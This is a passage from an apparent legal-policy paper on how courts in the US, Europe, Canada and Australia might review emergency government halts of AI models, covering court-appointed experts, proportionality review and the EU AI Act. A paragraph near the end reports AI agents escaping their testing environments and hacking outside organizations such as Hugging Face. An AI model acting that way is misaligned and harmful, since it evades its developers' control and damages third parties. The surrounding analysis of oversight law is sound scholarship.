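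The procedure fits the problem in some ways, since it gives the company a hearing before the order, keeps sensitive evidence sealed and limits the judge to questions one person might be able to answer in a day. But the automatic grant favours the government so strongly that the procedure is not far from an agency-first design. Thomas Merrill and Margaret Merrill argued in *Dodd-Frank Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2014) that it raises serious constitutional problems, including whether a company gets a fair hearing on such short notice. The courts have not settled the point. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge by several states as premature because the government had never used the power, and regulators did not use it in the bank failures of 2023 either.

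An AI version would need changes, because bank supervisors know a company's accounts long before it fails and judges are familiar with insolvency, whereas a dangerous capability may appear in one evening's tests. The judge could still decide within a day whether the statute covers the model and whether the testers obtained the results they report, and leave for later the harder question of how much danger those results imply. The authority would have to prepare by inspecting models early and agreeing on test methods with developers before any emergency.

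The most important provision would be the default if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours. When a judge cannot follow the evidence and so does not rule, the halt will begin if silence counts as approval, but the model will stay on sale if it counts as refusal.

A third design would let the authority act first but make the order lapse unless a judge confirms it. Surveillance law already works this way in emergencies, when the attorney general may authorize a wiretap but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. An AI halt could last 14 days, and the government would have to prove its case within that time. If a year-long halt costs $500 million, two weeks cost about $19 million, which is a modest price if the danger is real. Congress would have to bar the authority from issuing a new order on the same evidence after the first one lapsed.

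That arrangement seems best for models that run on the company's servers, because a mistaken pause does limited damage, while a mistaken release could do more. Requiring a judge's prior approval is easier to justify when the government's order would be irreversible, such as an order to destroy a model's weights. An emergency rarely requires destroying the weights, since the company can keep them offline while a court decides.

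## Expert help for judges: appointed experts, special masters and science courts

A judge who has to rule on a halted model within days may not understand the tests behind the halt. American judges can appoint a neutral expert witness, consult a technical adviser or hand part of the work to a temporary official called a special master. Some European courts have engineers and scientists as judges. In a lawsuit against an AGI authority, the APA's rule confining the judge to the administrative record would limit all of this help.

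### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may appoint an expert witness whether or not a party asks for one. The expert reports findings to both sides. Each side can question the expert under oath and still call its own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets.

*Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports a survey of active federal trial judges conducted for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 431 judges who replied, 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and about half of those had done so only once. Yet 87 percent of those who answered the question thought such experts would help in at least some cases. The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and some gave more than one reason.

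| Reason | Judges |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such an unusual step | 50 |
| Each side should present its own evidence and attack the other's | 39 |
| Neutral experts are hard to find | 14 |
| Somebody has to pay the expert | 14 |
| The judge notices the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

The procedure was still rare two decades later, according to *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013). Judge Richard Posner had appointed Sidak as a neutral expert to assess damages in a lawsuit.

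When judges appoint an expert, the expert's view usually prevails. In 51 of the 58 cases that judges described to Cecil and Willging, the outcome matched the expert's advice or testimony. One judge told them that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case". That may overstate the expert's power, because judges tend to appoint one when the parties' experts are deadlocked or one side has no expert, and almost any neutral opinion would then be decisive. But a dispute over a halted model is likely to be deadlocked in this way, so one unelected person could end up deciding it.

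### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that silicone had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares how two judges got help with the science.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had about 70 cases and appointed four technical advisers. An adviser helps the judge understand the evidence and does not have to testify. No detailed rule governs the role, so the parties may never learn what the adviser told the judge. After the plaintiffs objected, Jones agreed to put his questions in writing, communicate with the advisers on the record and let lawyers question them about their reports. The advisers finished in about four months and cost about $76,000 in total. Three of them found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an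 epidemiologist, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was handling the early stages of about 27,000 cases. In 1996 he used Rule 706 to appoint an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. In November 1998 they reported that existing research did not link the implants to these diseases, and independent scientific panels later agreed. The work took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million that the parties paid for lawyers to represent the experts.

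The report weakened the plaintiffs' position. Hooper and colleagues found that cases kept settling at about the same rate, but that claims for these diseases lost value, and judges cited the report when they excluded the plaintiffs' experts. The report's effect is hard to separate from that of other research published at the time. The panel was meant mainly to produce videotaped testimony for trials across the country, but in March 2001 technicians were still editing the tapes, and most of the cases had settled.

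Most of the panel members thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines. Even a year would be too long for an AI case, because the company would probably have replaced the model by then. Jones's four months are a more realistic guide, but he had the advantage of asking about published research. The tests behind the example order would be a few hours old, and nobody outside the authority would have checked them.

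### The special master in the Microsoft case

Judges mostly use special masters for time-consuming work around a trial, such as supervising the exchange of documents, calculating damages or checking that a company obeys a court order. In 1997 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson gave Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig a much larger job, appointing him to hear the evidence and propose findings on the facts and the law in a case against Microsoft. The Justice Department had accused the company of breaking an antitrust settlement by requiring computer makers to take its web browser along with Windows 95.

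The Justice Department defended Lessig's appointment, arguing that the matter was urgent and that he understood both law and technology. Microsoft (1997) cited his writings in arguing that parties should be able to examine a candidate's possible biases before an appointment. The appeals court halted his work on 2 February 1998 (Microsoft, 1998).

In June the D.C. Circuit (1998) revoked the appointment. The judges held that interpreting the settlement was Jackson's own job, and that he could not impose a "surrogate judge" on a company that objected. They rejected technical complexity as a justification, citing an older Supreme Court ruling that a complicated case is a reason to use an experienced judge. They added that if Jackson needed help understanding software, a Rule 706 expert would be better because both sides could cross-examine the expert.

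Since 2003, judges have had more freedom to appoint masters before and after a trial. But under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, appointing one for a trial without a jury still requires an exceptional condition, such as a difficult calculation of damages, unless the parties agree. In the example case, a master could sort through classified documents or check that the company had taken the model offline, but the judge would have to decide whether the halt was lawful.

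### Judges who are experts

In Germany, the Federal Patent Court decides most challenges to a patent's validity with a panel of three technically trained judges and two lawyers. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers 18 European Union countries, also has technically qualified judges. Expert judges can follow the evidence from the start and notice when a witness avoids a question. But nobody can cross-examine a judge, so the parties may not discover that a judge is relying on an outdated understanding of the technology.

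*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) proposes a federal court for the most complex cases in science and technology. A similar court for AI would suit the United States less well than patent courts suit Europe. Patent judges see a steady stream of cases, while halts of AI models would probably be rare. Federal judges also serve for life, whereas judges of the Unified Patent Court serve renewable six-year terms. A judge appointed in 2027 for their knowledge of AI might know very little about the systems of 2037.

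### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed something different in 1967: a body that would establish scientific facts for the government and leave the policy to others. A task force under President Ford worked out the details in 1976. Jurs describes a procedure that would have run roughly as follows:

1. The organizers pick a public controversy and separate its factual questions from the political ones.
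2. A case manager for each side sets out the facts that support it.
3. The case managers cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists, who come from neighbouring fields and have no stake in the dispute.
4. The panel publishes the statements nobody contested, its findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions the evidence cannot answer.

More than 250 people discussed the science court plan at a meeting in Virginia in September 1976. Political support faded after Ford lost the November election, and nobody held a full-scale test. The best chance for one was a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but the two sides never used the procedure. Some critics thought courtroom methods were a poor way to find the truth, and others feared an official body that could silence dissenting scientists. A review by Banks (1980) contains the harshest verdict, that the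 idea was "inherently unworkable".

The most serious objection was that facts and values do not separate cleanly. The critic Barry Casper argued that even the choice of which questions matter depends on political judgments. A hypothetical dispute over an AI evaluation shows how far this is true. Suppose the authority recruited 40 people with no training in biology and asked them to try a difficult laboratory step. Seven of the 20 who used the model succeeded, and three of the 20 who had only a search engine did. If the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least seven of the ten successes in the model's group about 14 percent of the time.

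Scientists on both sides could accept all of those numbers and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Researchers conventionally want the last figure to be below 5 percent, to guard against false alarms. An official who fears a pandemic might reasonably act at 14 percent, because missing a real danger could do far more harm than a needless halt. Scientists can estimate how likely each mistake is, but choosing which one to risk is a political decision.

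Kantrowitz's procedure could still be useful on a smaller scale. A published list of the facts that both the company and the authority accept would save a judge days of work. It would also make it harder for either side to present a disagreement about risk as a disagreement about science.

### What an expert may add

In ordinary lawsuits an appointed expert can produce new evidence. Cecil and Willging describe a judge who had to decide whether officials could build a school for children with disabilities on a site that opponents said lay over a fault line. Leading experts for the two sides contradicted each other. After the trial the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended further tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the school.

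A judge reviewing an agency's decision under the APA usually cannot consider the results of a later test, because they would not be in the administrative record. There are a few exceptions. The Ninth Circuit, for example, lets judges consider outside material that explains technical terms or a complex subject, so an expert may explain the record but not add to it.

In the example case, an appointed expert could explain what the 14 percent means, or point to a page where the testers wrote that they had switched off the model's safeguards. The expert could not give the judge results from a new trial, such as a repeat with 400 people or a test of a rival's model, as grounds for cancelling the halt.

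Some expert comments fall between explaining the record and adding to it. For example, an expert might tell the judge that 20 people per group are too few to support any conclusion, a criticism the authority has never answered. A company would normally have to raise such a point with the agency first, but here the halt came overnight and the company had no chance. The sensible response would be to send the order back so that the authority either runs a larger trial or explains why the small one is enough.

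Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by bringing in neutral experts before a lawsuit, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it puts its outside committee's views in the record. An AI statute could give an independent panel ten days after an emergency halt to comment on the tests and require the authority to reply. A judge could then check whether the reply answers the criticism, which takes much less technical knowledge than judging the tests.

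This would help most in the appeals courts, where companies would probably have to bring many of these cases and where judges don't normally hear witnesses. Those judges can still get technical instruction, as when the D.C. Circuit arranged for a specialist to teach its judges the basics of computing before the main Microsoft antitrust appeal.

### Judges who consult AI

Judges can now ask a chatbot about a technical record. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked several chatbots about the word "landscaping" in an insurance dispute and described the experiment in his opinion. Other judges have been less careful. In 2025 two federal trial judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors and that their staff had used AI tools to help draft.

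A proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. It covers evidence the parties offer, so it would not apply to a judge who consults a chatbot in private.

An AI tool could be very useful for finding the relevant pages in a 10,000-page record. It is riskier to ask one whether the authority's tests were sound, because its answer would draw on material outside the record and the parties could not cross-examine it. The tool might also come from the company suing, or from a rival that would gain from the halt. If judges use AI for more than searching, they should at least show both sides the questions and answers and let them respond. For classified results, they would need a system the government had approved for classified material, which would give the executive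 branch some control over the judges' tools.

### Finding someone neutral

Human experts could have the same conflicts of interest. Many of the people who best understand the most capable models work or used to work for the few companies that build them, and may own shares in those companies. Most of the others work for government testers, who would be on the opposite side of the lawsuit, or for outside evaluators that need the companies' cooperation.

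Judges had a similar problem in the breast implant cases, where toxicologists without ties to the manufacturers were hard to find, and screening did not eliminate it. In April 1999 the plaintiffs asked Judge Pointer to dissolve his panel because one member had had dealings with a former implant maker, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. According to Hooper and colleagues, the member had asked the company to help fund a conference on an unrelated subject. Pointer refused to dissolve the panel because he found the member's work unbiased and his own instructions ambiguous, but he let the plaintiffs question the member at length about the dealings.

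Kantrowitz's preference for neighbouring fields would help. A statistician and a virologist could assess most of the 40-person trial without having worked for an AI company. But they might not notice if the testers had underestimated the model by using it clumsily, or had given the volunteers more help than a real attacker would get. To catch such errors, the court would need someone with direct experience of such models, and each side should be able to cross-examine that person.

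Judges also tend to recruit experts through people they know. Judge Jones found his advisers with the help of a medical professor who was his first cousin. Nobody objected at the time, but in an AGI case the choice of expert could decide whether a halted model returns to the market. A safer method would be to draw up a list of candidates before any emergency, publish their financial interests and let each side strike out a few names.

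## Proportionality review in Europe and the Commonwealth

An American judge reviewing the example order could ask only whether the authority had kept within the law and explained itself, even if the judge fully understood the tests behind the order. British and European judges can often ask whether the halt was justified, using proportionality review, which tests whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The European Union's courts apply it to EU measures generally. British courts apply it mainly when a measure interferes with a human right, which can include a company's right to its property, or when a statute requires it.

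### One bank among many

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered every financial firm in the country to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury gave the bank no warning, and the order took effect three days later. The bank estimated that it lost about $25 million in revenue a year. Its case later led to the UK Supreme Court's first closed hearing.

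When the case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2013, Lord Reed divided proportionality into four questions:

1. **Aim.** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. **Suitability.** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. **Necessity.** Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. **Fair balance.** Does the harm to the people affected outweigh what the measure is likely to achieve?

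In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the Treasury's aim of hindering a nuclear weapons programme easily passed the first test, but the Treasury lost by five votes to four because it could not explain why it had chosen this bank. According to the court's summary, the majority found that the risk was inherent in banking and that comparable banks posed it too. Ministers had also given Parliament a different justification from the one their lawyers gave in court. Lord Reed, whose four questions British courts still use, dissented because he thought the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgment and had good reasons for not involving every Iranian bank.

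The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have heard the bank before making the order. A right to sue afterwards was inadequate because the order took effect immediately. The duty to consult does not apply when consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose, and an AGI authority might claim that exception if it feared that a company would publish its model overnight.

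American judges would also have been suspicious of an unexplained choice of target. But under *Chenery* they would have ignored any justification the Treasury thought of later, while the British judges considered it and rejected it. An American agency that loses can often reissue its order with better reasons, but better drafting cannot fix a halt that a court has found does more harm than good.

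Both sides could argue about the example order under the four questions, using the earlier figures of $500 million for the cost of the halt and $1 trillion for the damage from a pandemic.

| Question | The authority's argument | The company's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Preventing mass deaths is important enough | None worth making |
| Suitability | The halt stops people from misusing this model | They can misuse a rival model with the same weakness |
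| Necessity | Determined attackers get past any safeguard | Selling only to vetted customers would remove most of the danger |
| Fair balance | At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the halt is worth $1 billion | The halt removes a tenth of the danger, so it is worth $100 million |

Judges do not always apply the proportionality test strictly. In *Shvidler* (2025), the UK Supreme Court upheld the freezing of a businessman's assets under sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It confirmed that judges must assess proportionality for themselves, but gave ministers a wide margin in deciding how to respond to Russia, as Zybutz (2025) explains in *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*. Lord Leggatt dissented because he saw no rational connection between freezing the assets and the aims of the sanctions, according to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges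 to Sanctions Designations*. If an AI company challenged an order to halt its work, courts would probably defer to the government on security questions in the same way. The company's best argument would be the one that worked for Bank Mellat, that the government had singled out one company for a danger its rivals share.

### How much power an EU agency may hold

EU law allows insulated agencies but limits their discretion. The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran Europe's early coal and steel community, had let private bodies in Brussels manage a scrap metal scheme, and an Italian steel company challenged the levy it had to pay. The community's court annulled the decision. It held that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" (quoted in Patrin 2021), which judges can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion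 that amounts to making economic policy, because that transfers responsibility to someone else. In *Romano* (1981) the court added that agencies may not adopt rules with the force of law (Simoncini 2025).

The EU kept creating agencies anyway. In 2012 it let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall) when a threat to financial stability required it. The United Kingdom, then a member, argued that this gave ESMA far too much political discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) quotes one of the court's advisers, who had described the problem as balancing the benefits of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

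The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the power in January 2014. In its press release on *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the court listed the limits it relied on. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat that national regulators had failed to deal with. It had to consider side effects, consult the EU's board for financial risk, and review each ban at least every three months. The court found these powers "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. It also observed that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, as Sven Giegold's *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) notes, and that the current treaties expressly let agencies adopt general rules.

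The statute behind the example order might fail this test, because it neither defines "unreasonable risk" nor requires the authority to consult anyone or review its halts. European legislators may insulate officials but must define their powers, whereas Congress may grant broad discretion but, after *Slaughter*, probably cannot insulate the officials who use it. A European AGI authority could satisfy the rule by copying ESMA's limits, including the three-month review, which would suit fast-changing models.

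### How closely EU judges check predictions

Merger regulators, like AI regulators, have to predict harm. In 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive, blocked Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, from taking over Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to make customers buy Sidel's machines. The EU's lower court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005).

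The Commission had complained that the lower court was substituting its own opinion for the Commission's. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some leeway in economic judgments, but said that judges must check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges should expect especially good evidence when the predicted harm is several years away and the chain of cause and effect is hard to establish. The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite approach in *Baltimore Gas*, where it deferred to the agency's nuclear forecasts.

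Courts give regulators more leeway in health cases. In December 1998 EU governments banned four antibiotics from animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread from livestock to people. Pfizer was the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, and the EU's own scientific committee had found that it posed no immediate risk to public health. The EU's lower court still upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It held that officials may act before science proves the danger, and may reject their experts' advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or demand that a product carry no risk at all.

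That is a useful middle position for AI. The authority could halt a model after tests in which it helped novices with dangerous laboratory work, even if nobody could estimate the chance of a pandemic, but not merely because nobody had proved the model harmless. Pfizer also failed to get the ban suspended during the case, so virginiamycin had been out of European feed for more than three years when the court ruled.

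### The fight over the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) is highly insulated from political control. The EU treaties forbid its leaders from taking instructions from governments, and an ordinary law cannot change that. Its mandate is limited to monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to elected governments.

In March 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began a programme under which the central banks of the euro countries bought government bonds to raise inflation to just below 2 percent. By November 2019 they had bought more than €2 trillion. A group of Germans, including the businessman Heinrich Weiss, complained to Germany's Constitutional Court that the ECB was making economic policy and financing governments. In 2017 the German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling.

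The Court of Justice upheld the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme in *Weiss* (December 2018). It reasoned that the bank has to make forecasts and complex technical choices on which economists disagree, so judges should intervene only if it has made an obvious mistake. The Court checked that the bank had given reasons and considered alternatives, and found no such mistake.

On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling, the first time it had rejected a judgment of the Court of Justice in this way. The vote was seven to one, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). The German court's press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), objected that the EU judges had asked only whether the programme "manifestly" went too far. The court argued that such review would let the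 ECB gradually expand its own powers. It also accused the EU judges of ignoring the programme's economic effects, though they consider actual effects in almost every other area of EU law.

The German judges then reviewed the programme themselves. The ECB had asserted that inflation was too low and that no milder measure would work, but the judges found no sign that it had weighed the side effects. The programme made borrowing cheaper for governments, reduced the return on savings and kept unviable companies in business. The court gave the ECB three months to show that it had balanced these effects against its goal; otherwise Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part and sell its bonds. The judges did not find that the programme itself was disproportionate, and they rejected the claim that it illegally financed governments.

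Three days later the Court of Justice replied that only it may declare an act of an EU institution unlawful (*BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*, European Sources Online). The ECB sent documents to the German government and parliament rather than defend itself before the German court. Both accepted the ECB's arguments (*Germany's top court rejects complaint against ECB bond buys*), and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In April 2021 the German court dismissed two applications to enforce its ruling (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and dropped them in December, after the government formally committed to the primacy of EU law.

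The German court and the Court of Justice both applied proportionality but disagreed about how strict the review should be. The German court had the better argument about the danger of insulating a public body. If voters cannot remove its leaders and judges intervene only when a mistake is obvious, little stops the body from widening a narrow mandate. An AGI authority could do this by using its power over catastrophic risk to protect jobs or favour local companies. But the Court of Justice was right to worry about who should decide, because if every national court could overrule an EU regulator, a model might be legal in Germany and illegal in France, and the regulator could never be sure that its decisions would hold.

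In practice, the German ruling required some paperwork from the ECB. Just Money reads the ruling as finding a procedural fault that a proportionality review could repair, and the review did repair it. In effect, the German court asked for what *State Farm* requires, a reasoned account of an important aspect of the problem, and got it without ending the programme.

### Canada and Australia

Before the United States abandoned Chevron, Canada and Australia had settled on opposite answers to how far judges should defer to an agency's reading of the law.

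Canada's leading case is *Canada v Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, except the children of a foreign government's diplomats, representatives and employees. An official decided that this exception covered the children of spies and cancelled his citizenship. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada sided with Vavilov, and seven of them used the case to restate the rules of judicial review.

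Under those rules, courts presume that they should uphold any reasonable decision, including an agency's interpretation of its own statute. The judge starts from the agency's reasons and asks whether they are coherent and fit the statute and the facts. Decisions with grave consequences for someone need fuller reasons. The official in Vavilov's case had ignored strong signs that the exception was meant for people with diplomatic immunity. An AGI authority in Canada could therefore choose among several sensible definitions of "unreasonable risk", but a halt justified in a few hurried lines would probably fail.

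Judges still decide constitutional questions and legal questions of central importance to the legal system for themselves. They also decide legal questions for themselves when the legislature has given people a right of appeal to a court. A Canadian drafter can so choose how much deference courts give the authority on the law by including or omitting a right of appeal.

Australian judges decide what the law means without deferring to agencies. The High Court declined to adopt Chevron in *City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), which concerned a waste treatment plant near Adelaide. The planning authority needed the local council's agreement if the plant was a "special industry", roughly one that gives off offensive fumes, and it decided that the plant was not. The High Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether the plant was a special industry, though they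 may give weight to the authority's view of the facts.

Australian lawyers call a condition a jurisdictional fact if the agency has no power unless the condition actually exists. A ban on any model "posing" an unreasonable risk might be read as setting such a condition, and a judge would then have to decide whether the model was dangerous, possibly with new evidence. To avoid this, Australian legislators often write "if the Authority is satisfied that" the risk exists. The court then asks whether the authority reached that view reasonably. Under *Webster v. Doe*, similar wording in a US statute could deprive the company of APA review altogether.

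Australian regulators have worked for decades without judicial deference on questions of law, which offers some reassurance about how American agencies will manage after *Loper Bright*. But Australia also has a general tribunal that can reconsider many federal decisions on their merits and replace them, and the United States has no equivalent.

### The AI Act in court

The EU already has something close to an AGI authority. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting mostly through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can test a model, appoint outside experts and request source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* (a page of its online guide to the Act). It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Because the Commission holds these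 powers itself, *Meroni* is less of an obstacle than it would be for a separate agency. The Commission is independent of national governments, but the European Parliament can dismiss it.

The European Commission followed with detailed rules in July 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and may have the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch them. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts, who cannot be its employees, can usually read the file without redactions, though not the Commission's internal documents. This resembles the access given to cleared counsel in some American cases, but extends it to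 technical experts.

The most important rule lets the Commission issue something like the example order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company appears to have broken the Act. A test showing that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself, though the Commission could probably argue that the company had failed in its duty to reduce serious risks.

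A company might have a strong objection to this rule. The Act required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, and a power to ban a model in an emergency is hard to describe as either. EU law does not let the Commission use such implementing rules to add to the legislation. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already covers keeping models off the market. The EU courts would decide, and they do not defer to the Commission on what the Act means.

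The July regulation also does not set out a hearing before an emergency ban. But the Act gives model makers the procedural rights in an earlier EU law on market surveillance (Springlex, 2024). Under that law, an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The example order would satisfy this rule if the hearing followed quickly.

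A company normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not suspend the decision, though the court can order a suspension. The judges may only annul or uphold most decisions, but they may cancel, reduce or increase fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer with sales of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, and suing would carry a small risk because the judges could increase the fine.

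Citizens who want stricter enforcement have as much trouble in the EU courts as in the US federal courts. A private person can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually, and a general fear of AI does not meet that test. Member states, unlike American states, can sue without showing any injury. If the Commission accepted a company's promises and made them binding, a government that thought them too weak could ask the court to annul that decision.

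The first test may come soon. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

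Any fine would probably lead to a dispute over whether the Act applies, since it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this exclusion covers the incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might argue that an agent's attack on a real company took place in such conditions. The companies would reply that the phrase refers to planned trials, not escapes. The Commission would have an easier case if a company was already selling the model in Europe when it escaped.

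## Whether stronger review moves power from agencies to judges

A European judge who rules that a halt does more harm than good is making a decision about AI risk, and voters cannot remove the judge for it. American judges usually have less room to weigh the harms, but critics of *Loper Bright* still accuse them of taking power from regulators. The accusation would matter more for an AGI authority, because judges who serve for life could end up deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

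### The charge

When the Supreme Court (2024) overruled Chevron, Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had turned itself into "the country's administrative czar". She argued that many disputes about a statute's meaning are really about policy. For example, one law called for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and applying it meant deciding how many aircraft could fly over the canyon, where and when. In her view, dictionaries and legal training help little with such decisions, while an agency has staff who know the subject and reports to a president who answers to voters.

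"An unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" is a similar phrase, because people who agree about the size of a danger can still disagree about whether it is unreasonable.

Many law professors shared Kagan's alarm. *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence* (Desai 2025) collects their reactions. Rachel Barkow saw a revolution in how the law divides authority between "unelected federal judges and politically accountable agency officials", and Abbe Gluck called the decision "a judicial power grab".

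Kagan added that Congress had been content with Chevron. In forty years it had opted out of the doctrine in only two statutes that she knew of, and it had never passed the bills to abolish it. This is weak evidence of what Congress wanted, since most bills fail whatever their merits.

### What the judges' defenders say

An AGI authority could choose to test any model, while a judge has to wait for someone to sue. Judges normally explain their rulings in writing, higher courts can reverse them, and Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes a court's reading. Judges also have some connection to voters, because an elected president nominated them and the Senate confirmed them.

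These limits would restrain judges, but less in AI cases than in most others. Standing rules favour halted companies, so those companies would largely choose which questions reach a judge. The Supreme Court often grants or refuses emergency stays without giving reasons, and a stay may decide whether a halted model ever returns to the market. Congress can overrule a court's reading of a statute but not of the Constitution.

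Chief Justice Roberts gave a more ambitious answer in a passage that Law Dork's *The big picture* quotes: "Agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Courts do." The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) defends the ruling with Roberts's argument from the text of the APA. If that argument is right, the Court took back work that Congress had assigned to judges in 1946 and did not seize power from agencies.

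Kagan called Roberts's argument "malarkey". She pointed out that under Chevron, the agency's view had counted only when a judge could not reach an answer through interpretation.

The disagreement is over whether an ambiguous statute still has a right answer. If it doesn't, a judge who resolves the ambiguity is making policy rather than finding the law. One AI statute can raise both kinds of question. Lawyers can reasonably argue from the text about which computation counts toward a numerical threshold, but they can't determine from it how dangerous a model must be to qualify as "dangerous." *Loper Bright* lets Congress leave the second kind of question to the agency, so the objection that judges are making policy is strongest when Congress, through careless drafting, has not clearly done so.

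Desai calls *Loper Bright* "a Declaration of Judicial Independence", a statement that courts, not the president's officials, have the final word on what the law means. He rejects both the complaint that the Court grabbed power and the claim that it rescued the country from runaway bureaucrats. As evidence, he notes that Roberts criticizes no agency interpretation from the Chevron years and keeps both delegation to agencies and Skidmore respect for their views. Desai expects little practical change because agencies still know more than judges and have far more staff.

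In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) also thinks researchers should look beyond legal formulas. Deference may depend partly on how much work judges can handle, so he proposes studying the periods when Congress gave the courts more judges and clerks. A judge with a few clerks and a 10,000-page record on an AI model has a practical reason to trust the agency under any legal doctrine.

The early figures do not fully support either Desai or his opponents. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* reports that agencies' success rate on questions of statutory meaning has fallen by about 13 percentage points since Chevron. Before there were any such data, the law professor Cass Sunstein, quoted by Sohoni, thought a rise of three or four percent in the rate at which courts reject agency readings would be surprisingly small, and a rise of 30 or 40 percent shockingly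 large. A 13-point drop falls between the two, well short of a takeover by judges but large enough to matter to agencies.

### How much a judge's party matters

If judges only worked out what the law means, the president who appointed them would matter little. Miles and Sunstein (2006), in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, tested this on 253 appeals court rulings from 1990 to 2004 on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). They generally classed an agency decision as liberal if a company or industry group had challenged it. Democratic appointees were about 14 percentage points more likely than Republican appointees to uphold a liberal decision, and 19 points less likely to uphold a conservative one.

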